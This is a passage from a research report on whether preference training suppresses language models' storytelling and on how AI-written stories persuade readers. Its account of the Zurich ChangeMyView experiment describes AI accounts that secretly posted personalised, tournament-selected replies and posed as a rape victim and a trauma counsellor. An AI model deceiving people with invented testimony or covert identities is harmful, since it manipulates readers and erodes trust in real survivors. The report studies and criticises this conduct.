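If reward models have seen few comparisons between stories, they should also be bad at telling good stories from poor ones. Two recent tests suggest that many are. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, excluding pairs with factual errors, bad grammar or large differences in length. Trained annotators had rated one text in each pair as better. Four standard reward models, which output only a score, picked the better text 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On English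 fiction, their accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%. Reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding did much better. The best one reached 81.8% on the English texts overall and 89.6% on English fiction.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, picking the one preferred story from four, where guessing is right 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o acting as a judge, was right 66.3% of the time. Specialised reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and four of the eight did worse than guessing. Existing reward models also tended to favour AI-written stories over human-written ones.

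Xia and colleagues then trained a small open model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, which raised its accuracy from 53.5% to 75.0%. This suggests that a lack of such data was a large part of the problem. However, AI models ranked most of the test stories before people checked the results, and AI also labelled roughly half of the training pairs. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better agreement with other AI models rather than with human readers.

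Both tests compare stories with other stories or creative texts. A reward model that cannot recognise a good story may lead to worse stories, but not necessarily fewer.

### Asking for help and asking to be persuaded

Most people in these datasets wanted help with something, and raters may have marked responses down for being unhelpful rather than for the labelled feature. Movva and colleagues report that responses emphasising sustainability in Community Alignment had a win-rate change of −34 points, although 75% of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. The raters probably disliked how these responses handled the request, not sustainability itself. For example, one person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand.

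An unrequested story could lose for the same reason. Someone who wants to know how to build a website has no use for even a well-told story about how a florist built hers. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model may then apply what it has learned too widely. A model trained on comparisons that off-topic answers lost might also penalise a story in a conversation where it would help.

The strongest reason to suspect a real penalty on persuasive stories is that raters like direct answers. In Community Alignment, concrete and practical suggestions gained 36 points. On Reddit, concise and direct advice gained 31, and Tulu responses that directly answered the prompt gained 41. A persuasive story usually leaves its conclusion unstated. If that is how stories lower resistance, raters tend to dislike, in an assistant, the quality that makes stories persuasive. No feature in the study isolates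 this quality, so this is a guess, but it is a more plausible reason to suspect a penalty than the 48 points for paragraphs.

All seven datasets are public and may differ from the ones companies use for their leading models. Companies also collect unpublished ratings and can give raters their own instructions about what makes a good answer. For example, a company that wanted its chatbot to write well might tell raters to ignore formatting. The public data can show that some raters have a preference, but not how much it influences any particular commercial model.

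A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of layout from that of storytelling. Researchers could write the case for a lower speed limit as an argument in bullet points, an argument in paragraphs and a story in paragraphs, all about the same length, and have people and reward models compare them. Preferences between the two arguments would show the effect of layout, and preferences between the story and the argument in paragraphs would show the effect of storytelling. The result may well depend on the request. People who ask "What are the effects of a 30 limit?" will probably choose the bullet points, but someone who asks for help convincing the neighbours might prefer the story.

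## Does training remove storytelling or only make it rarer?

If a reward model scores stories low, training will make a chatbot tell fewer of them, but the chatbot may still tell one well when somebody asks. Training can change how often a model tells stories, how good they are and how much they move readers, and any of these can change without the others. A resident who asks about speed limits and gets bullet points can't tell whether the model could have written Bernard Tully's story.

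### From a reward to a share of answers

Preference training balances high scores against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard result for a model that strikes this balance perfectly:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The old probability is the starting model's chance of writing a particular answer. The formula multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and the symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%. β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a large β keeps the model close to where it started. When β is small, even minor differences in reward have large effects.

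Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers to "Should our town lower its speed limit?" are stories, and that the reward model scores every story 1.05 points below every other answer, which is the gap between paragraphs and lists in Community Alignment. With β at 1, the formula multiplies each story's probability by exp(−1.05), or 0.35. Stories fall from 30% to 10.5% while the other answers stay at 70%, so after rescaling, stories make up 13% of the total.

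The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of β and for the two largest storytelling effects in Tulu.

| Reward gap for stories | Feature it comes from | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.05 | Paragraphs, not lists (Community Alignment) | 13% | 5% | 0.001% |
| −0.16 | Creative or narrative content, not analysis (Tulu) | 27% | 24% | 8% |
| +0.24 | Imaginative or fictional storytelling (Tulu) | 35% | 41% | 83% |

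These figures are illustrative. The 30% is made up, no real reward model gives all stories the same score, and the first row assumes that every answer without a story is a list. But the table shows that the strength of training matters as much as the raters' preference. At β = 0.1, a preference of 0.16 points against stories, which raters would barely notice they had, removes almost three quarters of them. An equal preference for stories would put them in most answers.

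The starting model in this formula has normally already been through supervised training, in which it learns to imitate example answers. The 30% therefore excludes any stories lost at that stage.

### When the user asks for a story

The formula never reduces a probability to zero. In the most extreme case in the table, the model would still tell a story about once in 85,000 answers. A user who wants a story can get one by asking, because the request changes which answers the model chooses among.

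When somebody asks for a story, every reasonable answer is a story, so every answer loses the same 1.05 points. If the model would write one of two stories, with chances of 60% and 40%, the formula at β = 1 multiplies both chances by 0.35, giving 21% and 14%. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives 60% and 40% again, so the penalty cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in general, adding to the reward an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the ideal trained model unchanged.

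Many requests fall between these two cases. Someone who asks for help convincing the neighbours could get a story or a list of reasons, so the penalty would still count against the story. The penalty may also differ between stories. If a reward model gives lower scores to long paragraphs or unstated conclusions, stories with short paragraphs and an obvious moral will score higher than other stories, even when the user asked for a story.

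Real training also only approximates the formula, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. The same network writes every answer, so training on practical questions could alter how it writes fiction. The formula is therefore a reason to expect the ability to survive, but only tests of actual models can confirm that it does.

### Requested stories become more alike

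Current models still write stories on request. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for a story 20,000 times, with prompts as plain as "Write a story". Nearly all the stories had a named character and a setting. But 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, half featured a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

The models' training data does not fully explain the repetition. Hamilton and Mimno searched the published training data of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Fewer than 4% of the stories in its later training contained any of the 11 words. By stage, the share was 3.0% in supervised training, 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in the final reinforcement learning. They suspect that training favours stories free of adult content and copyrighted characters, but they did not test this.

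Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a more general explanation, which is that raters prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, choosing pairs in which both answers had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. (The researchers measured predictability with a base model, which has only learned to continue text.) If the reward includes a bonus for predictability, with weight α, the formula becomes:

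new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness/β)

This bonus still has an effect when someone asks for a story, whereas a penalty on all stories would cancel out. For example, the starting model might choose among three equally useful plots 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α equals β, the formula squares each probability. After rescaling, the shares are 78%, 20% and 2%, so the least common plot nearly disappears even though no rater objected to it.

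In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue a Kafka story 100 times from the point where the narrator asks a policeman for directions. In 50 of the continuations, the policeman tells him to take the second left. A reader who saw only one of these might think it original. This repetition is therefore more of a problem for a campaign that sends a different story to every household than for one that needs a single good story.

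### Calmer, more even stories

The effect of training on an individual story matters more for persuasion. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Narrative Flattening* with four versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, saved at successive stages of training. They cut off 3,353 human-written stories partway through, had each version continue them, and compared the continuations with the original endings. The table shows the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

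| Measure | Human authors | Base model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Unevenness of movement between topics | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

A story scores high on unevenness if it lingers on one scene and then jumps to another, rather than moving on in equal steps. The fully trained model's stories are calmer, steadier and more alike than the human ones. The base model's stories aren't ideal either, since nearly half their sentences express conflict.

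Preference training accounts for only part of the change. Variation in style fell from 6.03 to 0.84 in the supervised stage, then to 0.49 in the preference stage. Unevenness fell by about the same amount in both stages. The final stage barely affected either measure. Li and colleagues also had to prompt the base model differently from the others, which may explain some of the drop in the supervised stage.

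These changes could plausibly make a story less persuasive. In *ARGUS*, comments that aroused curiosity were the most likely to change a poster's view. Li and colleagues found that expressions of surprise and curiosity became much rarer. But sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the supervised stage, and a story like Bernard Tully's depends more on those than on conflict.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on which human authors the model is compared with. The fully trained OLMo model's share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity was about 21 percentage points lower than that of *New Yorker* stories, but only 6 points lower than that of amateur stories from a free website. A campaign story probably has more in common with the amateur ones. OLMo's writing may also be unusually flat for a model. About 20% of its sentences were of this kind, while three other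 model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, reached 33% to 39% in their continuations of *New Yorker* stories, close to the human 41%.

Li and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the stories, and they make no claim about the stories' quality. A calmer story might hold readers' attention less well, or it might be easier to follow.

Sentence style changes too. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of texts, including fiction and television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style and tone. The models trained to follow instructions wrote dense, noun-heavy prose whatever the genre. GPT-4o used participle phrases such as "leaning on his agility" 5.3 times as often as people did. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*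 (2025) also found that a base model, Llama 3.1, matched human variation best.

Reinhart and colleagues and Li and colleagues both gave the models a long sample to match, and the trained models still drifted away from it. This drift is harder to dismiss as a default than a preference for bullet points is, because the sample gave the models a clear cue to write differently. But each study relied on one fairly simple prompt, and a better one might have worked.

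### How much a different prompt brings back

Zhang and colleagues show that the loss of variety after training can depend on the prompt. They measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama, at successive stages of training. With an ordinary request for one poem, variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised training and 10.8% after preference training. When the prompt asked for five poems at a time and the probability of each, variety stayed around 30% throughout.

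After preference training, the ordinary prompt produced 24% of the base model's variety and the new prompt produced 67%. The new prompt involved no retraining, so the model must have kept the ability to write the extra poems. The remaining third may be lost, or a better prompt might recover some of it.

The gain for stories was smaller. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of stories at 2.74 with the ordinary prompt and 3.06 with the new one. The stories were already more varied than the poems, which scored 1.90. Variety is only indirect evidence about persuasion, since a model could write five very different stories that all fail to persuade readers.

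Other methods can restore variety, but they are weaker evidence of what a trained model has kept. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that further supervised training can bring a model's variety closer to a target, whether it starts too low or too high, but new training can teach an ability as well as uncover one. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) combined a base model with its trained version and got long stories with more varied turning points, at about the same quality. The base model helped write them, so the trained version might not have produced that variety alone.

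### Rules against claiming human experiences

A developer's rules can also steer a model away from some stories. A chatbot that told a resident about walking its granddaughter to school would be lying, so a developer that wants an honest chatbot has good reason to forbid such claims and train the model not to make them, even if raters love the story.

A rule like this mainly removes first-person testimony. The chatbot could still tell Bernard Tully's story in the third person, present it as fiction, or write a monologue for a character in a play. It could also help a real grandfather describe what happened to him. But losing testimony is important for persuasion, because the canvassers whose stories worked in Tennessee and California talked about themselves or someone they knew, which a chatbot that follows the rule can't do.

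Asking for a story cancels the penalty on stories in general, but it would not cancel the penalty on first-person testimony. If a user says "Tell me about a time you were nearly hit by a car", the model can invent an incident or explain that it has never crossed a road. Training can favour the honest answer every time, so invented ones will stay rare however often people ask. A low rate of first-person stories may therefore result from training for honesty and be weak evidence of how well the model can tell stories.

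Models also make other people's writing less personal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found half as many pronouns in essays people wrote with AI as in essays they wrote themselves, and interprets this as a shift away from arguments based on first-person experience. When people asked for minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. A general preference for formal prose is a more likely cause than an honesty rule, because the experiences belonged to the human writers. The pronoun count is only a rough measure of lost personal testimony, since it also includes words like "it" and "they".

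The loss is much smaller when the text is already a story. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models asked to improve personal narratives used 9% fewer first-person pronouns and 31% fewer contractions. The first-person narration mostly remains, but it sounds more formal. If stories appeal partly because an ordinary person seems to be talking, the formality might weaken that appeal slightly, though the study measured only language.

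Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confabulation* that training models to eliminate false answers could also suppress a useful tendency to tell stories. They used a model to score how story-like the true and false answers were in three collections. False answers averaged 0.62 and true ones 0.52 in the first collection, and the gap was about as large in the second.

The evidence for this is thin. People wrote the original replies in the first collection, so the gap there is not evidence about AI. In the third collection, ChatGPT wrote the false answers, which scored 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the true ones. Sui and colleagues also did not compare a model before and after training it for accuracy. Their argument is most plausible for invented anecdotes presented as fact, which accurate models ought to avoid anyway.

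### Persuasion at different stages of training

Measures of style and variety can't show whether training makes a model less persuasive, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion directly. The study randomly assigned 835 people in the United States to read either neutral texts or arguments from one of four AI models. Each person read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. All the AI arguments were tailored to the reader's background and values.

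Three of the models were successive versions of one small model:

| Text | Average attitude change (study's scale) |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy texts | 0.103 |
| Same model after supervised training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Same model after further preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Supervised training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation then added 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. With about 175 people in each group, the margin of error on the 0.03 is roughly 0.2 either way, so this stage might have modestly helped or harmed persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues say their result does not establish that the two versions are equally persuasive.

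The study provides little evidence about ordinary preference training, because its labels recorded which of two arguments had changed people's minds more, not which answer a user liked better. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model was similar in that respect, and it did make some models more persuasive. The labels also came from the same collection of arguments as the supervised training, so there may have been little left to learn from them.

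GPT-4's result is another reason for caution. The model had a persuasive prompt and the same personal information, yet its messages were no more persuasive than neutral text. Single messages from the newer GPT-4o did persuade people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not register their plans in advance, and they measured attitudes only immediately after reading.

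The experiment gives some reason to think that preference optimisation doesn't remove a persuasive skill learned just before it. Its main limitation is that the texts were arguments, and a model might keep its skill at argument while getting worse at stories.

### Telling a lost ability from a changed default

So far, the evidence suggests that training makes models less likely to tell stories by default, rather than unable to tell them. Models still tell stories when asked, and a different prompt recovers much of the variety that training seemed to remove. The main evidence against this is that trained models drift towards their own style even when given a long sample to follow. None of this evidence shows how much the stories persuade readers.

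A proper test would use two versions of the same model, saved just before and just after preference training. The earlier version should already have had supervised training, because a base model follows instructions poorly and could fail for that reason alone. Researchers would first ask both versions ordinary questions, such as whether to lower a speed limit, and count the stories in their answers. A drop in the later version would show only that the model tells stories less often by default.

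They would then ask both versions for a persuasive story, trying several detailed prompts and keeping the best results from each. They would randomly assign each reader to a story or an argument from one of the versions, or to a control group. If the two versions' stories persuaded readers equally, preference training would have left the ability to tell persuasive stories intact, even if the model rarely used it. If both stories and arguments were less persuasive after preference training, that would suggest the model had become less persuasive in general.

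Even if the later version's stories were less persuasive under every prompt tried, it might still have the ability, because the right prompt may be hard to find. To test this, the researchers could train both versions briefly on the same small set of good stories. If the later version matched the earlier one after a few examples, it had probably kept most of the skill. If it needed far more training than the earlier version to reach the same level, that would be good evidence that it had lost the skill.

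Such an experiment would need about 1,600 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two versions' stories. That is roughly nine times as many readers as Dalmiere and colleagues had in each group.

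## What happens when an AI tells the story

Nearly all the evidence that stories persuade comes from stories written by people. Stories written by AI could have a different effect because they are more or less absorbing, or because readers respond differently when they know an AI wrote them. Researchers can separate these two effects by hiding who wrote the stories in one experiment and, in another, giving everyone the same story but telling some readers that a person wrote it and others that an AI did.

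### AI-written stories with the author hidden

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, had ChatGPT (GPT-4) write its own versions of stories that social scientists had used in earlier research. Across three experiments, the AI versions often absorbed and persuaded readers as much as the originals did.

Less expectedly, Chu and Liu found that readers argued back less against the AI version in two experiments and about equally in the other. Greater absorption can't explain this, because the AI version was never more absorbing and was less absorbing in one experiment. Chu and Liu suggest that the model's fluent, logically coherent writing made its stories seem true to life. AI stories may contain fewer of the slips that Green and Brock's students circled as false notes.

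Human writers did slightly better in a study with more stories. Appel, Malecki and colleagues (*I, ChatGPT*) gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a set topic, such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 model, wrote a story on each of the same topics. Each of 380 readers then read one of the 200 stories without being told who wrote it. Transportation averaged 4.90 out of 7 for the students' stories and 4.65 for ChatGPT's, a gap of 0.21 standard deviations. Readers enjoyed both equally and could not reliably tell whether a person or ChatGPT had written their story.

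Pronouns could account for most of the gap. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' stories but 0.2% of ChatGPT's, and stories with more personal pronouns absorbed readers more. A user could probably narrow the gap by asking for a first-person narrator. The study compared students with a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the best human writers or the best models. It also did not measure readers' attitudes.

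These experiments give no strong reason to think that a story has less effect when an AI writes it. Both compared AI-written stories with human-written ones, so they don't show whether an AI's stories persuade better than its arguments.

### Stories about the reader's own future

An AI can also write a different story for every reader. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that asks a person about their life and writes the opening of a story in which a policy problem affects them. The person continues the story for six or seven minutes, while the AI offers short continuations they can accept or ignore.

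The first experiment had 1,007 American participants and a story about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. The second had 894 participants and a story about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the system's advantage over each alternative in standard deviations. "Closeness" is how relevant and easy to imagine the problem felt.

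| Outcome | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Attitudes, satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The effect on satellite attitudes is large for a few minutes of writing, but the expert stories used for comparison were not very persuasive. The figures imply that people who read one were only about 0.13 standard deviations more supportive of satellite security than people who had written about something unrelated, and slightly less supportive of science funding. The expert's story about science funding also had a different plot, in which a new treatment cures a girl's cancer.

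Attitudes to science funding were probably harder to change because people already had them. The subject had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over two years. Among people who knew little about science funding, the system beat the expert's story by 0.32 standard deviations, but the difference was close to zero among everyone else.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured transportation, but it was not the main route to persuasion. When they pooled the two experiments, the personalised story increased transportation only to the extent that it made the problem feel closer. Closeness was also more strongly linked to attitudes than transportation was. Feeling distant from a problem resembles one of the seven kinds of resistance in Moyer-Gusé's model, the belief that a danger could never affect you. But the researchers measured closeness and attitudes at the same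 time, so coming to support the policy may have led people to report more closeness.

It is also unclear how much of the persuasion came from the AI. Participants accepted 4,068 of its 23,496 suggestions, and those who accepted more were no more persuaded. People may have partly persuaded themselves. The experiments tested the whole system at once, so they can't separate the effects of personalising the story, supplying its opening and having people write it.

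Personal detail also caused problems. Some participants didn't believe the 14-month wait, and one suggestion described a writer phoning an aunt who had died. Other participants became so interested in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Similarly, a reader could finish Bernard Tully's story worried about one bend in Mill Road but with no opinion on speed limits elsewhere.

A story can fail to persuade even when it is about the reader's family. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some read a formal, factual report. Others read the same content in AI-written letters, either from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child, whose name, age and location they had provided.

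The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy compared with the report. The estimated differences were −0.01 for letters from a stranger and −0.05 for letters from the reader's own child. Donations to a tree-planting charity were 3 to 4 percentage points more common after the letters, but this difference could be due to chance. The child's letters did no better than the stranger's. Both kinds also made the better future seem less likely, which may have offset some of the benefit of empathy.

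This is closer to a test of story against argument, although the report was neutral in tone and did not argue for a policy. Every group read something about the climate, so the result could mean either that the letters and the report persuaded people equally or that neither persuaded anyone.

The analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who opened both versions of the future, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. Of these, 659 read the report, and 515 and 480 read the two kinds of letter. If the groups started out roughly equal, as planned, more people abandoned the letters than the report. That would make the remaining groups less comparable, and it would also be evidence against the idea that stories hold an audience better.

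### What an AI label changes

Messingschlager and Appel (2022) argue that readers expect a realistic story when the author has relevant experience, and that this expectation makes them more likely to become absorbed. An AI has no such experience, so naming it as the author should reduce absorption even when the text stays the same.

The evidence mostly suggests that labelling a story as AI-written lowers transportation (readers' absorption in the story). Appel and colleagues report that in Messingschlager and Appel's experiments, the label lowered transportation by about 0.45 standard deviations for stories set in the present day, roughly twice the gap between ChatGPT's stories and the students' stories. The drop was smaller for science fiction, as the researchers expected. Chu and Liu also found lower transportation when they labelled a story as AI-written.

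Whether readers like a story less when they think AI wrote it is a separate question. The headline of the University of Florida's news article about Chu and Liu's study, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, overstates the evidence. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 people one of two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude, crediting it to a human writer, to Claude or to nobody. Average ratings for creativity, enjoyment and similar qualities were 4.72 out of 7 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest penalty for crediting AI.

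The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. Their typical estimate was 148 minutes for the human writer and 6 minutes for Claude. People who thought a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more. The researchers excluded 43 of the 300 people recruited because they could not correctly say who the author was supposed to be. Readers outside an experiment may miss a small label at the top of a page at least as often.

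Chu and Liu provide the most direct evidence on persuasion. In their experiments, the AI label reduced absorption, increased counterarguing, and weakened beliefs that matched the story. The other two label studies cannot confirm the effect on persuasion, because one measured absorption and the other measured readers' ratings.

Results for arguments are mixed. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which people talked to ChatGPT after being told they would talk to a human expert, a layperson or ChatGPT. They became less certain of false or unsupported beliefs whatever they had been told. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, covers two less favourable results. An AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. In a study of 554 people, conversations with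 an AI reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human.

Labeling a message as coming from an AI may well weaken a story more than an argument. A resident can check the council's injury figures no matter who supplied them, but has to take someone's word that a van nearly hit Bernard Tully's granddaughter. If the label does weaken stories more, an AI that identifies itself has more reason than a human persuader to rely on facts. This remains a guess, because no study discussed here put the same label on a story and an argument making the same case.

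### Explanations that researchers call narratives

Research on AI advice uses "narrative" in yet another sense, to mean written in ordinary prose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of this kind, which have no characters or plot. This report classes them as arguments, so the study is evidence about persuasive explanations, not about stories.

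The researchers gave 320 people facts about a series of individuals. Half predicted whether each student would pass a class, from details such as weekly study time and past failures, and the other half predicted whether each person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction first, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and prompt. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also read an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

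No type of explanation made people significantly more or less accurate, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The increase was nearly significant for persuasive explanations and smaller for extremely persuasive ones, whose exaggerated language may have put people off.

Accuracy didn't improve, even though the model was usually right, because people followed the AI more when it was wrong as well as when it was right. With the prediction alone, they were fairly good at rejecting its mistakes, and the explanations seem to have weakened that ability. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and each type of explanation had only 80 readers. But it shows why a study of AI stories should measure more than agreement, since a story that persuades people to accept the AI's view helps them only if that view is right.

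### The Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView

The best-known case of an AI telling invented life stories took place on ChangeMyView, Reddit's debate forum, where University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), some of the accounts claimed relevant experience, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

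The researchers described their method in a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the personalised condition, a model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For every post, the system drafted 16 replies, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before an account posted it, usually after about 15 minutes.

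The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. They counted how often a comment earned a delta for changing the poster's view.

| Condition | What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and guesses about the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
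| Community-aligned | The post, plus training on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised condition's rate would have put it in the 99th percentile of regular commenters. The researchers also reported that no user suggested the comments came from an AI.

The comparison with humans was not randomised. Each AI reply was selected from 16 drafts, whereas the human rate covers ordinary comments. More than half of the posts the AI replied to also dropped out of the analysis. If posters who were unimpressed by the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's true success rate was lower than reported.

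The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and nobody had agreed to take part or to let an AI profile them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are debating people. A moderator told Retraction Watch that earlier researchers had asked permission or only observed, whereas this team had manipulated members.

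The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They said that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the AI, that the subject was important enough to justify the breach, and that they had reviewed every comment. They also wrote in their summary that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. Swissinfo reports that the committee had also called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended telling participants as much as possible and following the platform's rules. Retraction Watch later found that the researchers did not follow these recommendations.

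The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it argued against suppressing the results, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit suspended the accounts, and its chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published, as the outlet reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

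Apart from its ethical problems, the experiment can't show whether the invented stories worked, because the researchers varied only what the model knew about the poster and how they had trained it. They did not assign which comments would include a story or which accounts would claim an identity. The AI succeeded at nearly the same rate in the generic and personalised conditions, which suggests that guesses about the poster added little. The rest of its success could have come from stories, claimed identities, good arguments or the tournament.

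Stories and false identities are particularly hard to separate here. An account that describes surviving an assault tells a story and also claims a survivor's authority. "As a trauma counsellor, I disagree" claims authority without telling a story. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 comments from the experiment, examines how the accounts used such claims to establish authority. Analysing the comments afterwards can show how often a tactic appeared and whether comments that used it earned more deltas. But the model chose when to use each tactic, so it may have claimed to be a survivor mainly in debates where posters were readier to change their minds.

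The community-aligned condition is at most indirect evidence against stories. Its model did worst after being trained on human comments that earned deltas, which Nabhani and colleagues found tend to be more story-like. But the condition used only that one model, while the other two drew on several, and it is unclear from the summary whether its comments contained more stories.

### Fiction, true stories and invented testimony

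The Reddit accounts' stories were objectionable because readers took them for somebody's real experience. An AI can tell stories without misleading readers in this way. Suppose residents are debating the speed limit online, and an AI tells the story of the van on Mill Road. It might say that Bernard Tully is invented. It might retell what a real Mr Tully told the council. Or it might post the story from an account in his name, although he doesn't exist. The wording could be almost the same each time, but residents would be justified in drawing different conclusions.

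If the AI says that the story is fiction, residents learn what a near miss might be like without being told that one occurred. The label may not make the story much less persuasive, since Green and Brock found that readers' beliefs changed about as much whether a story was labelled fact or fiction. The letters from 2050 are also openly fictional, because no parent could mistake them for real post. Fiction can still mislead. Readers of "Murder at the Mall" came away with beliefs about how common stabbings are, and an AI could use openly fictional stories to make a rare danger seem common.

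A true story gives residents some evidence, because it shows that the road has been dangerous at least once, though not how often. Mr Tully should have a say in whether an AI uses the worst morning of his year in a campaign. The AI may invent details, as it did with the dead aunt, but somebody can check the story with him.

Readers may distrust an AI's involvement in a story even when the story draws on real material. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) tested AI-written stories for use in public decisions. Several people in its online experiment were upset to learn that an AI had written the stories, possibly because they assumed it had made up the citations too. Participants in a real civic setting mostly accepted the AI's role.

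Invented testimony gives residents false evidence. They may reasonably change their minds after reading a neighbour's account of a child who was nearly killed, when neither the neighbour nor the child exists. A chatbot also gives false evidence when it invents an acquaintance, as the storytelling prompt in the political conversations required. Invented testimony also lets the AI benefit from readers' trust in people who have lived through something, while avoiding the drop in absorption that an honest label tends to cause. An unscrupulous campaign therefore has more to gain from inventing witnesses than from writing fiction.

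Admitting the deception later may not undo its effect. In Musolff and colleagues' tests, discredited explanations apparently kept influencing even people who said they had not been influenced, though a vivid account of an assault might leave a stronger or weaker impression than a comment about a company. Some of the harm also falls on people who never read the invented story, such as real survivors who post on ChangeMyView and now have to convince readers that they are real.

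## Should story-based persuasion be tested separately?

AI companies and government institutes already test how well models can persuade or manipulate people. Stories need a separate test only if a model could use them to persuade people and still score low on the existing tests.

### What current tests measure

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has run dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants in two years, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Its researchers helped Hackenburg and colleagues run their political conversations, in which storytelling was one of eight prompts. That team contacted participants again a month after the first experiment, but reported the follow-up results by format, not by prompt.

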